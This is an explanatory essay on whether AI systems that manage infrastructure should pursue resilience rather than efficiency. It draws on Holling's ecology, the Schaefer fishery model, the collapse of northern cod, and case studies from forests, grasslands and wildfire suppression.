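# Resilience rather than efficiency as an objective for AI managing complex systems

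## Efficiency, resilience and what an AI controller is told to pursue

Power grids, reservoirs, rail networks and data centres need constant adjustment. A person or a program monitors the system and responds by, for example, opening a valve, starting a generator or moving computing work from one machine to another. AI systems are beginning to take on parts of this work, and whoever installs one has to decide what it should pursue. It could run the system as cheaply as possible, or it could keep the system able to withstand shocks, which usually costs more in an ordinary year.

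Since the 1970s, ecologists have argued that managers who held fisheries, forests and rangelands to a high or constant yield often made them more prone to collapse. Some researchers now fear that AI could do the same to infrastructure by running it for efficiency alone. Their analogy between living and engineered systems may not hold everywhere.

Suppose a town takes its water from a reservoir and can also pay to pump water from a river. The *controller* decides each day how much to take from each, and could be an engineer, a simple program or an AI system. Its *objective* is the quantity it has to maximize or minimize, here the yearly pumping bill. A *constraint* is a limit it must respect even when breaking it would improve the objective, such as always keeping at least 20 days' supply in the reservoir. *Efficiency* is the water delivered per unit of cost under expected conditions. *Slack*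 is stock or capacity that is unused in normal times but available in a disturbance, here the water still in the reservoir when the rains arrive.

A controller that minimises the bill will end every dry season with almost exactly 20 days' supply, because storing more would mean paying for more pumping. The engineers meant 20 days as a minimum, but it has become the normal level. If the rains come six weeks late one year and the river is too low to pump, the town will run out of water after 20 days. It would have got through with 60 days' supply, but keeping that much would have meant paying for extra pumping every year.

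An economist might reply that the engineers gave the controller the wrong costs. Suppose rains this late come once in 20 years, running dry costs the town $40 million, and the larger reserve costs $1 million a year. The expected loss without the reserve is then $2 million a year, so a controller that counted this loss would keep the reserve on grounds of cost alone. In this example, efficiency and resilience conflict only because the objective leaves out the rare shock. But an AI controller has to estimate the risk of that shock, usually from past records, and a ten-year record has about a 60 percent chance of containing no such year. A controller trained on a record without one would treat the reserve as pure waste.

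### Two meanings of resilience

The ecologist C. S. Holling gave "resilience" its two technical meanings. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), he reserved "resilience" for a system's ability to absorb change and persist, and used "stability" for a quick return to equilibrium. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), he called both properties types of resilience. *Engineering resilience* is how fast a system returns to its normal state after a small disturbance. *Ecological resilience* is how large a disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different, self-sustaining state.

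The usual picture is a ball at the bottom of a valley. The ball's position represents the system's condition, and a disturbance pushes it up the slope. If the sides are steep near the bottom, the ball rolls back fast, and engineering resilience is high. Ecological resilience depends on how far away the ridge is. If the ball crosses the ridge, it rolls into a neighbouring valley and stays there after the push ends. The two valley floors are *alternative stable states*, conditions in which the same system can persist under the same outside circumstances. The ridge is the *threshold*, beyond which the system moves to another stable state instead of returning. The distance from the ball's present position to the nearest ridge is the *safety margin*.

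A system can absorb change for a long time and then shift quickly, as a small crater lake in Italy did. Holling cites sediment records showing that the lake stayed poor in nutrients and low in productivity while the land around it turned from steppe to grassland to fir and oak forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, a highway that slightly altered how water drained into the lake. The lake then changed quickly towards a nutrient-rich state. Because the drainage had changed, the lake is better evidence that a system can have a threshold than that it can have two states under the same conditions.

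Speed of return and distance to the threshold can vary independently, and a one-line equation is enough to show it. Let *x* be how far a system is from its normal state, and let it change at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*r* · *x* · (1 − *x*/*a*).

When *x* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the disturbance dies away at rate *r*, so *r* measures engineering resilience. At *x* = *a* the bracket is zero, and beyond that point it changes sign and the system keeps moving away from its normal state. So *a* is the threshold, and its size measures ecological resilience. Suppose system A has *r* = 1 per day and *a* = 10, while system B has *r* = 2 per day and *a* = 5. B recovers twice as fast from small disturbances, and an operator who had seen only those would prefer it. But a shock of size 6 would push B past its threshold, while A would recover.

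Holling cites thirty years of survey data on Canada's major forest insects that offer some evidence of the same split in nature. In regions with an extreme climate, the insect populations swung widely but survived the extremes. In milder regions, the populations were steadier but much less able to cope with a freak season. Because the regions have different evolutionary histories, this comparison does not prove that holding a particular population steady would make it fragile. In 1973 Holling himself said only that it was "at least conceivable" that efforts to secure a maximum fish catch, or a water supply that never fluctuates, might raise the chance of extinctions.

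By 1996 he was much more certain, and he had a mechanism. In the later paper, the valley changes shape over time. Management that holds one variable constant alters the slower parts of the system, such as soils or the mix of species, and this lowers the ridge until a push that was once too weak sends the ball over. Ecological resilience then falls even though engineering resilience "might be great". A controller that monitors only the ball would get no warning, because the ball is still at the bottom of the valley, where the objective requires it to be.

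Holling also raised a counterexample to his own argument. Birds and mammals thrive even though they hold their body temperature within a narrow band close to the lethal limit. He compared the range of internal temperatures that different animals can survive and found about 40 degrees Celsius for cold-blooded land animals, 30 for cold-blooded water animals and 20 for warm-blooded animals, so tight regulation did go with a narrower margin. According to Holling, warm-blooded animals cope with this narrower margin because they regulate temperature through five different mechanisms, from evaporative cooling to metabolic heat, that work over overlapping ranges. None of the mechanisms is notably efficient, and together they take ten times the metabolic energy that a cold-blooded animal needs. If he is right, an AI system that holds a grid or a reservoir close to a set value need not ruin it, provided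 that the means of control are varied and someone supplies the resources to run them.

The case for pursuing resilience rather than efficiency depends on whether the system has a second stable state, or valley. Holling accepted that if a system has only one stable state, or if engineers can design it to have only one, then measures such as return time are the only ones that make sense. He thought nature was different. Whether power grids and computing networks resemble nature in this respect is a factual question that can't be answered from the ball-and-valley picture.

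*Robustness* means keeping performance acceptable across a stated set of disturbances or model errors, which is different from both kinds of resilience. If engineers show that a reservoir would have kept the taps running through every drought since 1950, the reservoir is robust to those droughts. The check does not cover worse droughts, how fast the reservoir refills, or whether it recovers at all after a failure. A system can also be ecologically resilient without being robust. A forest that occasionally loses much of its fir to insects and then regrows has persisted, but its performance is not acceptable to a sawmill that needs fir every year.

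### Who has applied the worry to AI

Victor Galaz and colleagues made this argument about farming, forestry and fishing in 2021. They said that managers who optimise a landscape for a few goods often undermine the rest of it over the long term. Yields of the chosen crop rise, but biodiversity declines, along with the pollination and pest control that depend on it. AI systems that put efficiency ahead of redundancy and diversity could speed up this loss. Part of their reasoning is that automation seems to pay best on large farms, which can spread its fixed costs over more land, so investment in it favours bigger and simpler landscapes. They also warned that models trained on past ecological conditions are likely to fail when an ecosystem changes abruptly.

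Galaz and colleagues wrote that efficiency is not dangerous in itself and may well be desirable in engineered systems such as energy and traffic. Their separate concern about those systems was that closer connections between machines let a small internal failure spread. People who cite this work for the claim that AI will make power grids brittle are therefore going further than it does. Even for farms and forests, Galaz and colleagues listed the loss of resilience as a question for research, and they expected it to be hard to answer because many other things drive changes in land use.

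*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment written for the German Informatics Society, states the conclusion more firmly. It draws on Galaz and colleagues, among many others. In Schön and colleagues' account, concentrated power, limited governance, market pressure and opaque technology shape how companies develop AI. These conditions feed mechanisms such as rebound effects, where lower costs lead to more use, and path dependencies, where early choices become hard to undo. The results they list include weaker socio-ecological resilience, meaning the resilience of communities together with the ecosystems they depend on. The evidence is a narrative literature review and six interviews, two for each of three case studies, and Schön and colleagues say the interviews are there to illustrate the scheme. The assessment shows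 that the worry has spread since 2021, but it does not independently measure the effect.

The best-known advocate of resilience in computing is Moshe Vardi of Rice University. In *Efficiency vs. Resilience*, Vardi (2020) complained that his field teaches students to judge an algorithm almost entirely by the time and memory it uses. He took his definitions from the columnist William Galston, for whom efficiency comes from optimal adaptation to an existing environment, while resilience requires the capacity to adapt when the environment changes disruptively. One of his examples is sexual reproduction. Simulated annealing, a search method that improves one solution by many small changes, generally beats methods that imitate sexual reproduction at finding the best answer to a fixed problem. Following the computer scientists Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou, Vardi explains that animals still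 reproduce sexually because mixing genes favours those that work well alongside many others, so the species copes better when conditions change.

Vardi has since applied the argument to AI. In a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, Vardi (2025) described the goal of AI research as raising efficiency by reducing human labour, and argued that resilience is more important. He gave the Wheeler Lecture at Cambridge on the same theme in October 2025.

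His diagnosis of computer science seems fair, though, as he acknowledges, builders of databases and distributed systems have worked on fault tolerance for decades. Extending it to AI controllers is less convincing, because "efficiency" means using little computing time for an algorithm but keeping little spare water for a reservoir. Even a very fast program could compute a plan that keeps 60 days' supply, if its designers gave it that objective. Reducing human labour is a third kind of efficiency, although it may also remove some slack if the people who leave were the ones who knew how to improvise.

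In *Balancing efficiency and resilience objectives in pursuit of sustainable infrastructure transformations*, Markolf, Helmrich and colleagues write about infrastructure in general and are more moderate than Vardi. They find that optimising the use of resources often conflicts with redundancy and diversity, consider this tension underexplored, and argue that a system needs both efficiency and resilience to last.

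### What AI does in infrastructure in late 2026

An AI system that forecasts demand or recommends a plan leaves the action to a person, while one with direct control acts on its own. Most of the uses that grid operators and governments describe in public are advice, forecasting and planning. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection planning, the process of deciding how new plants and large customers can connect. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting. The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is closer to grid operations, and *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) described it as funding tools to manage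 them and to support operators in real time. Some of the government's work is aimed at resilience. In November, department officials said that AI was helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026).

The choice of objective also matters when the AI only gives advice. If an engineer accepts the cheapest recommended plan every day of the dry season, the reservoir ends up at 20 days' supply, just as it would under direct control. New York's auditors have warned of a "growing dependency" on AI among the state's utilities, according to Utility Dive. Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, questioned 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential for an increasingly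 volatile power system but worried about its reliability, stress and the skills it would demand. The sample is too small to represent the whole profession.

Automatic relays were disconnecting faulty power lines long before AI, but how much direct control AI should have is still an open question. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes full automation for tasks such as balancing load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, and human approval before an AI system restores service or reconfigures a network. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. The EU's AI Act leaves room for this approach. It classes AI systems as high-risk when they serve as safety components in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. It permits fully automated operation, but developers must design these systems so that people can oversee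 them and, where relevant, must build in operational limits that the system cannot override.

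## How maximising yield removed the safety margin in fisheries

Fisheries show especially clearly how pursuing an objective can use up a safety margin, because fisheries scientists wrote the objective as an equation. *Maximum sustainable yield* (MSY) is the largest catch that a fish population can replace indefinitely, according to a model of its growth. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie et al., 2023) traces the idea to 1954, when the fisheries scientist Milner Schaefer and the economist H. Scott Gordon introduced it independently. Schaefer's model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows that a manager can meet the objective exactly and leave the stock with no safety margin.

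### A fixed quota in the Schaefer model

Let *N* be the weight of living fish in the stock and *H* the weight that the fleet catches each year. The carrying capacity, *K*, is the size at which the stock stops growing if nobody fishes, and *r* is its growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. In the Schaefer model the stock changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) − *H*.

The term before "− *H*" is the surplus, the weight that the stock adds in a year. A small stock adds little because it has few parents, and a stock near *K* adds little because the fish compete for food. The surplus is largest at *N* = *K*/2, where it equals the MSY, *r* × *K*/2 × 1/2, or *rK*/4.

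Take a stock with *r* = 0.4 a year and *K* = 1,000 kilotonnes (a kilotonne is 1,000 tonnes). Its MSY is 100 kilotonnes a year, from a stock of 500. Now suppose the controller sets the same quota every year and the fleet always catches it. The stock holds steady wherever the surplus equals the quota, and solving the equation for d*N*/d*t* = 0 gives two such sizes:

*N* = (*K*/2) × (1 ± √(1 − *H*/MSY)).

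With a quota of 75, the stock's yearly surplus equals the catch at two stock sizes, 750 and 250. A stock slightly below 750 has a surplus larger than the quota, so it grows back. A stock slightly below 250 adds less than 75 a year while the fleet still takes 75, so it shrinks, which reduces the surplus further, until no fish are left. The safety margin between the stable state at 750 and the threshold at 250 is *K*√(1 − *H*/MSY), here 500, where *K* is the unfished stock size, *H* is the quota and MSY is the maximum sustainable yield.

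| Quota (kilotonnes a year) | Yield given up | Stable stock | Threshold | Safety margin | Years for a small disturbance to shrink by about 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25% | 750 | 250 | 500 | 5 |
| 96 | 4% | 600 | 400 | 200 | 12.5 |
| 99 | 1% | 550 | 450 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 0% | 500 | 500 | 0 | Never, if the stock falls below 500 |

Because of the square root, the last few tonnes of yield reduce the margin far more than the first few. Raising the quota from 0 to 4 kilotonnes reduces the margin by about 20 kilotonnes, while raising it from 96 to 100 removes the remaining 200. A manager who gives up 4% of the maximum yield therefore keeps a margin of 200 kilotonnes, and one who gives up 25% keeps 500. Engineering resilience falls too, as the last column shows. The two kinds of resilience can vary independently, but for a given stock under a fixed quota, both fall when the quota is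 set higher.

At a quota of 100 the two sizes meet, and any shortfall leads to a collapse that starts very slowly. If a bad year leaves the stock at 450, the surplus is 99, so the stock loses only 1 kilotonne the next year. After ten years it is at about 437, a change no survey at sea would detect. It takes 40 years to fall to 250, then only five more to reach zero. The fleet lands 100 kilotonnes in each of those 45 years, so a manager who watched only the yield would see no problem until the end.

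Small errors in the model have the same effect as bad years. If managers believe *r* is 0.4 but it is really 0.36, the true MSY is 90, and no stock of any size can sustain a quota of 96. A quota of 75 would still leave a margin of about 400.

An unfished stock in this model has no threshold, because however few fish remain, they multiply until the stock reaches *K*. The fixed quota creates the threshold. A system with only one stable state when left alone can therefore acquire another from the way its controller behaves.

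### Taking a share instead of a tonnage

If the controller takes 20% of the stock each year instead of a fixed tonnage, the catch is 0.2*N* and the stock settles at 500 kilotonnes, where 0.4*N*(1 − *N*/1,000) = 0.2*N*. The long-run catch is then 100 kilotonnes a year, so both catch and stock are the same as under the 100-kilotonne quota, but there is no longer a threshold below which the stock collapses. If a shock cuts the stock to 250 kilotonnes, the fleet takes 50 while the stock adds 75, so the stock grows. At 50 kilotonnes, the fleet takes 10 and the stock adds 19. Under the fixed quota, the fleet would take 40% of a stock of 250 kilotonnes, and a larger share every year after that.

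The two controllers have the same objective and reach the same target, but only one can destroy the stock after a bad year, so a controller's reaction rule can matter more than its target.

A rule called constant escapement reacts more strongly still. The fleet takes everything above a set stock size, such as *K*/2, and nothing when the stock is below it. *Revisiting Fishery Sustainability Targets* (Cattoni, South and colleagues, 2024) recounts a classic proof that this rule gives the highest long-run catch in a large set of simple models with random good and bad years. But Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out that it can close a fishery for several years running. Taking a constant share never does, which is a large part of its appeal. Under a fixed quota, the fish stock absorbs a shock, while under the other two rules the people who catch the fish absorb some or all of it.

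Taking a constant share is not always safe. Some species may have thresholds of their own, for instance because predators can keep a small population small. In a model of such a species with random variation, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues found that a constant share did considerably worse than constant escapement, though the two did equally well without the randomness. Setting the catch as a share also requires an estimate of the stock, since nobody can count the fish. If scientists overestimate the example stock by half, a nominal 20% is really 30%, and the stock settles at 250 with a yield of 75. If they estimate twice the true size, the fleet takes 40% a year, which equals *r*, and the stock dies out.

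### The collapse of northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. For centuries people fished them in shallow water, so the deep water where many of them spent the winter was a refuge, a safety margin that no manager had planned. *An Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (Lilly, Shelton and colleagues, 1999) describes how the refuge began to disappear in the 1950s, when longliners and European trawlers started fishing the deep water, eventually in winter when the cod were densely packed.

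Northern cod catches ran at 200,000 to 300,000 tonnes a year before the 1960s, according to *Cod in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Bishop, Anderson and colleagues, 1995). They averaged about 580,000 tonnes a year in the 1960s, and *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026) gives a peak of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. According to *Northern Cod*, a U.S. GLOBEC summary from around 1990, the total weight of cod aged three and over fell from just over 2.5 million tonnes in the early 1960s to about 500,000 tonnes in the mid-1970s.

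In 1977 Canada extended its control of the sea to 200 nautical miles and cut fishing sharply, and by the same estimates the stock grew to about 1.2 million tonnes by 1984. A growing Canadian trawler fleet replaced the foreign ships. The quota rose from 155,000 tonnes in 1980 to 235,000 in 1989, when the fleet landed about 238,000, according to the federal management plan *Groundfish Newfoundland and Labrador Region NAFO Subarea 2 Divisions 3KLMNO* (2022).

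Managers based these quotas on a target fishing rate known as F0.1, not on MSY. F0.1 takes a roughly constant share of the stock and is lower than the rate that would get the most weight out of each young fish. In principle this was the safer kind of rule for northern cod, but scientists overestimated the stock, and the fleet fished at a rate far above the target. Lilly and colleagues, who worked for the fisheries department, give several reasons for the overestimate. Scientists had changed how they calibrated their calculations. Each new year of data also tended to lower the estimates for earlier years, so the most recent figure, which set the quota, was usually too high. And in 1986 scientists took an abnormally high count from a research survey at face value.

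By early 1989 the scientists had recognised the error. At the target rate, the corrected estimate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes that year, but Canada set the quota at 235,000. It suspended the fixed rate in favour of gradual cuts, hoping to spare the industry hardship. In its summary, U.S. GLOBEC still expected further growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes, because the fish born in 1986 and 1987 looked plentiful. Those fish vanished from the surveys within a few years. Canada closed its fishery in July 1992, the survey index dropped steeply again that autumn, and the spawning stock reached its lowest recorded level in 1995.

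### Yield target, stock estimates and politics

A fleet that had fished at F0.1 would have taken much less, so the yield target did not directly cause the collapse. The pursuit of high catches probably did harm indirectly, by drawing in boats and workers that the government was later reluctant to idle. Holling describes a similar sequence in Pacific salmon. Hatcheries made catches larger and more predictable, fishermen invested and fished harder in response, and a growing number of less productive wild stocks became locally extinct. The industry then depended on a few hatchery-supported stocks, whose productivity began to fall.

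Overestimating the potential catch probably did more damage than the target did, at least until 1989. An official review from 1993, *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic*, found that managers had based the vast majority of quotas on scientific assessments, which had generally overestimated the potential catch. The subtitle of *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), a book chapter by Elizabeth Brubaker that the advocacy group Probe International posted online, blames politics for destroying the fishery. The review's findings fit badly with that view, because for most of the 1980s ministers could follow the scientific advice and still overfish.

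The case against the politicians is much stronger for 1989, because the scientists had corrected their numbers and the government chose a catch nearly twice what its own rule allowed. Lilly and colleagues cite simulations by their co-author Peter Shelton indicating that this choice turned what might have been a severe decline into a collapse. Simulations can't settle what would have happened, but the result fits the arithmetic of the Schaefer model. Canada cut quotas more slowly than the stock was shrinking, so it moved from taking a fixed share of the stock towards taking a fixed tonnage when the difference mattered most.

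Evidence from other cod stocks supports this conclusion. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) reported that the fishing rate rose as populations collapsed, meaning that catches fell more slowly than the number of fish. It also found that each spawner could still produce many replacements when the population was low, so the stocks had not lost their ability to recover before the fleets reduced them. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997) studied six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993 and detected no shortage of young fish beforehand. They calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall reduction of 20% in the number of young fish.

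How much nature contributed is still in dispute. The water was unusually cold in the early 1990s, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Reported catches were too small to explain how fast the cod disappeared. Either other causes killed the missing fish, or fishermen caught and discarded many more than they reported, or the surveys had made a gradual decline look sudden. Myers and Cadigan (1994) used a statistical model to test the first explanation in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, and Lilly and colleagues count their work among the analyses that found no support for a sudden rise in natural deaths in 1990 and 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model does contain such a rise, but a little later, with estimated natural mortality among cod aged five and over rising from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994.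 These are continuous rates. Sustained for a year, a rate of 0.4 would kill about 33% of the fish, and a rate of 2.5 about 92%.

If the department is right, fishing alone did not deplete the cod, and a more cautious fishery would also have suffered badly. But the department also estimates that fishing killed more of these older cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. The shock therefore hit a stock with little margin left. Lilly and colleagues likewise regarded fishing as ultimately the major cause.

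### Northern cod since the moratorium

The Schaefer model poorly predicts how northern cod recovered. In the model, if the fleet reduced the example stock to 20 kilotonnes and then stopped fishing, the stock would return to 500 kilotonnes in about ten years. Northern cod took three decades. Fishing killed less than 5% of the older cod a year from 2004 on, yet the spawning stock hardly changed between 2016 and 2024. This slow recovery does not show that the cod had a second, lower stable state under the same conditions, as ecologists might infer, because food and water temperature also changed, and the department links the cod's productivity to both.

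The spawning stock has since grown to about 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the limit below which the department classes a stock as critical, and the department gives a 70% probability that the stock is above the higher threshold for its "Healthy Zone". The limit and the threshold are 40% and 80% of the stock size that would produce MSY. The department has revised that size downwards, partly because cod of a given age now weigh less. It acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve between assessments by more than the change in biomass supports.

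Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent* lists quotas of 18,000 tonnes that year, 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. The department projected that with removals of about 64,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the current commercial quota, the stock would have a 44% chance of being smaller in 2029 than in 2026 and a 5% chance of being in the Critical Zone. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, objected to the latest increase.

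These risks are small compared with those of 1989, and the fishing rate is a fraction of what it was then, but two old weaknesses remain. The department has had to leave out all tagging data since 2020, because they conflicted with the catches and surveys and it kept having to revise its stock estimates. It also has not defined a removal reference, the fishing rate that a rule for cutting catches would be based on. Limits for the stock now exist, but if the stock shrank, ministers would still decide at the time how far to cut quotas.

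### Larkin's criticism and the record of managed stocks

Larkin (1977) argued against MSY in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, fifteen years before the cod moratorium. He wrote that fishing at this level leaves a population with few older spawners, so a run of poor years does more harm. A catch rate that suits productive local populations can also wipe out less productive ones caught alongside them, as later happened with the salmon. Managers can't obtain the maximum from every commercial species at once, because some eat others. Larkin also objected that the concept ignored the cost of catching the fish.

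The best evidence against abandoning the concept came much later. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) assembled trends for the scientifically assessed stocks that supply about half the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached the proposed targets. Regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance. The timing supports the view that management caused the improvement. According to the University of Washington, which led the project, fishing pressure on the roughly 880 stocks in the database had been falling since the mid-1990s, and average biomass had begun to rise by 2005. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Fish populations around the world are improving* (2020), also from Hilborn's university, adds that the United States tightened its law in 1996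 and the European Union in 2002, and that 78% of the stocks classed as overfished in a 2009 study had since improved.

Countries that can afford to assess their fish differ in many other ways from countries that can't, so the comparison between regions is weaker evidence than the trend over time. The average trend also depends on how it is calculated. In *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) computed the global trend in ten plausible ways, varying the weight given to large stocks and the biomass target, and found recovery in six. Up to 48% of individual stocks were still below their biomass target, and fleets were fishing up to 40% of stocks too hard. Britten and colleagues agree that exploitation rates appear to be falling in most assessed stocks. They dispute whether the fish have fully recovered, but they do not show that pursuing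 MSY prevents recovery.

Managers of many of the recovering stocks still pursued MSY or something close to it, but they had changed how they used it. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues report that American fisheries managers commonly set the harvest rate at, say, 80% of the rate that would give MSY. *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management* explains that the European Union aims for the MSY fishing rate but adjusts it when a stock falls below a trigger size. *Sustainable fishing harvest rates for fluctuating fish and invertebrate stocks* describes MSY as once the harvest that managers wanted but now mainly a way to generate limits, which means that part of the old objective has become a constraint, in the terms used for AI controllers.

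This makes it hard to blame optimisation itself. When stocks fluctuate, a fixed quota at MSY is not the optimal policy, since constant escapement yields more over the long run and also protects the stock. A controller that maximised long-run catch, with a good model and accurate counts, would let the catch vary from year to year, although steady catches suit processors and politicians. Holling's criticism was narrower than many summaries of it. He blamed "fixed rules for achieving constant yields", and both the Schaefer model and the events of 1989 support him.

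Good models and accurate counts are hard to get, however. Cattoni and colleagues compared three growth models using data from 284 stocks. Two of them, both standard, put the best stock size just below half of carrying capacity. In the third, the "hockey stick", a population grows at a constant rate until it hits a ceiling, and the best size depends on how fast it grows. For a stock that can grow by 25% a year, the best size is 80% of carrying capacity under the hockey stick and 47% under the most widely used standard model. Fewer than 5% of the data sets gave any one model a probability above 95%, so decades of records usually could not show which target was right. Managers lose less catch if they follow the hockey stick when the standard model is true than if they make the opposite mistake.

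## How suppressing variation and diversity made forests and grasslands fragile

In the Schaefer model, a fixed quota can destroy a fish stock, but it doesn't change the fish themselves, so the stock grows back along the same curve if the fleet stops in time. Managers of forests and grasslands held one quantity steady for years, which changed which plants grew on the land, how old they were and how evenly they covered it. These changes were harder to reverse, and they left the land able to absorb only smaller shocks than before.

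*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) defines the pathology as the loss of resilience that follows when managers reduce a system's natural range of variation. In this account, an agency first succeeds in controlling one troublesome variable, such as the number of insects in a forest. The system becomes more uniform, and industry invests because of that success and comes to depend on it. The system then breaks down under a shock it would once have absorbed.

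### Budworm, cattle and conifers

The spruce budworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat the needles of fir and spruce, and its outbreaks kill trees across eastern Canada. From the early 1950s, New Brunswick sprayed its forests with insecticide from the air. Holling reports that the spraying worked at first. Trees lost fewer needles and died later, the pulp and paper industry kept its wood supply, and companies built more mills. But a moderate infestation persisted, while the partly protected foliage became more uniform over larger areas. In the early 1970s, Holling concluded that a full outbreak would kill more trees than any before it.

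The agencies in charge had grown complacent. According to Holling, their staff believed they were controlling the budworm cheaply and had plenty of wood. In fact, the oil price and changes the agencies had made under public pressure were driving up the cost of spraying. Past logging had reduced the supply of harvestable trees, and years of mild defoliation were wearing down the mature stands. In the late 1970s a forest inventory finally showed that there was too little wood for the existing mills. Modellers had predicted this shortage. Clark, Jones and Holling used the conflict between people and the budworm over coniferous forest as the case study in *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design*. After the inventory, the province passed a new law on licensing and forest management, and Holling considered the result a hesitant step towards a more sustainable forest.

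New Brunswick fits the early steps of the pathology better than the last one. Holling's account includes success, investment and complacency, but the crisis was a shortage of wood, which logging had helped to cause, rather than the giant outbreak he had feared. Ecologists still disagree about what drives budworm outbreaks, so it is hard to say how an unsprayed forest would have fared. The case does show that a single measure can be misleading, because a controller that scored itself on needles saved each summer would have done well every year until the inventory revealed the shortage.

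The grasslands of eastern and southern Africa are a better example of how a system loses variety. Herds of wild grazers used to crop them hard and then leave them to recover. Two groups of grasses grew there, one with deep roots that could survive both grazing and drought. The other grew faster and tasted better to the animals, but drought could kill it because most of its mass was above ground. The fast-growing grasses gained on the hardy ones between bouts of grazing, and each new bout set them back, so both groups persisted.

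Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle, typically at a moderate and constant density. Without the bouts of heavy grazing that had protected the hardy, deep-rooted grasses, the fast-growing grasses always had the advantage. The land became more productive for a time, but the deep-rooted grasses declined, along with the soil and water they held in place. A drought that the mixed grassland would have survived could then turn the land into shrubland, where cattle find little to eat. This can happen even without overgrazing.

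German foresters planted a single species of tree. Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, quotes the political scientist James Scott on what followed. Hollow trees disappeared, and with them the woodpeckers and owls that nested there. Several species of spider also vanished. The foresters put up nesting boxes, reintroduced spiders and raised ant colonies, which local schoolchildren tended, with mixed results. In Scott's view, they were trying to recreate by hand what a diverse forest had done unaided, while keeping the single species that had caused the loss. The passage gives no figures for timber yields or dead trees, so it cannot show how much resilience the forests lost. The managers did respond to the side effects of control with more control, which Cox calls "lock-in".

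Holling and Meffe thought the agencies decayed in a similar way. After early success, an agency forgets its original purpose, stops research and monitoring, and concentrates on making its control more efficient. By then the public and industry depend on that control and demand more of it. But monitoring alone is not enough. Canada surveyed its northern cod every year and still overfished them, because scientists misread the surveys and ministers cut quotas too slowly.

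As a remedy, Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The rule is hard to apply because managers must know which variation is critical. A rancher who knew that occasional heavy grazing protected the hardy grasses could imitate it, but many managers probably discover which variation mattered only after they have removed it.

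### Fighting the mild fires and losing to the fierce ones

Firefighters can usually put out a small fire on a cool, damp day, but they can do little against one driven by extreme heat and wind, so if they fight every fire, the ones that escape are the worst. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, call this the "suppression bias". It is separate from the better-known problem that an area saved from fire accumulates dead wood and burns more fiercely later.

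In real forests the two effects occur together, and a warming climate adds a third, so Kreider and colleagues separated them in a simulation. They created 1,000 ignitions, each with its own date, wind and moisture, and simulated each one under five policies, from no firefighting to the maximum. They did this at 25 levels of dryness and then at 25 levels of fuel, and repeated each series 40 times, for a total of 5 million fires per series. Each ignition therefore had the same weather and fuel under every policy. No fire affected a later one, so firefighting could not raise severity by letting fuel build up.

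The simulation measured severity on a scale from 0 for unburned to 3 for the most severe damage. Maximum suppression raised average severity by 0.21. Without suppression, it would take 102 years of drying under a high-emissions climate scenario to produce the same increase. Maximum suppression also more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area under maximum suppression and 4% without suppression.

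Kreider and colleagues also tried a "progressive" policy, in which crews concentrate on the fiercer fires they can still control and let mild ones spread.

| Policy | Change in average severity as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | Years for burned area to double as fuel accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 0 | 39 | 94 |
| Maximum suppression | +0.21 | 14 | 19 |
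| Progressive suppression | −0.04 | 44 | 133 |

Much of the effect in these numbers comes from averaging over fewer fires. Suppose nine mild fires would burn 100 hectares each and one severe fire would burn 1,000. If crews put out all the mild ones, the severe share of the burned area rises from 53% to 100%, even though the severe fire is no worse and the total burned area falls from 1,900 hectares to 1,000. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area burned. The fast doubling under maximum suppression also starts from a smaller area.

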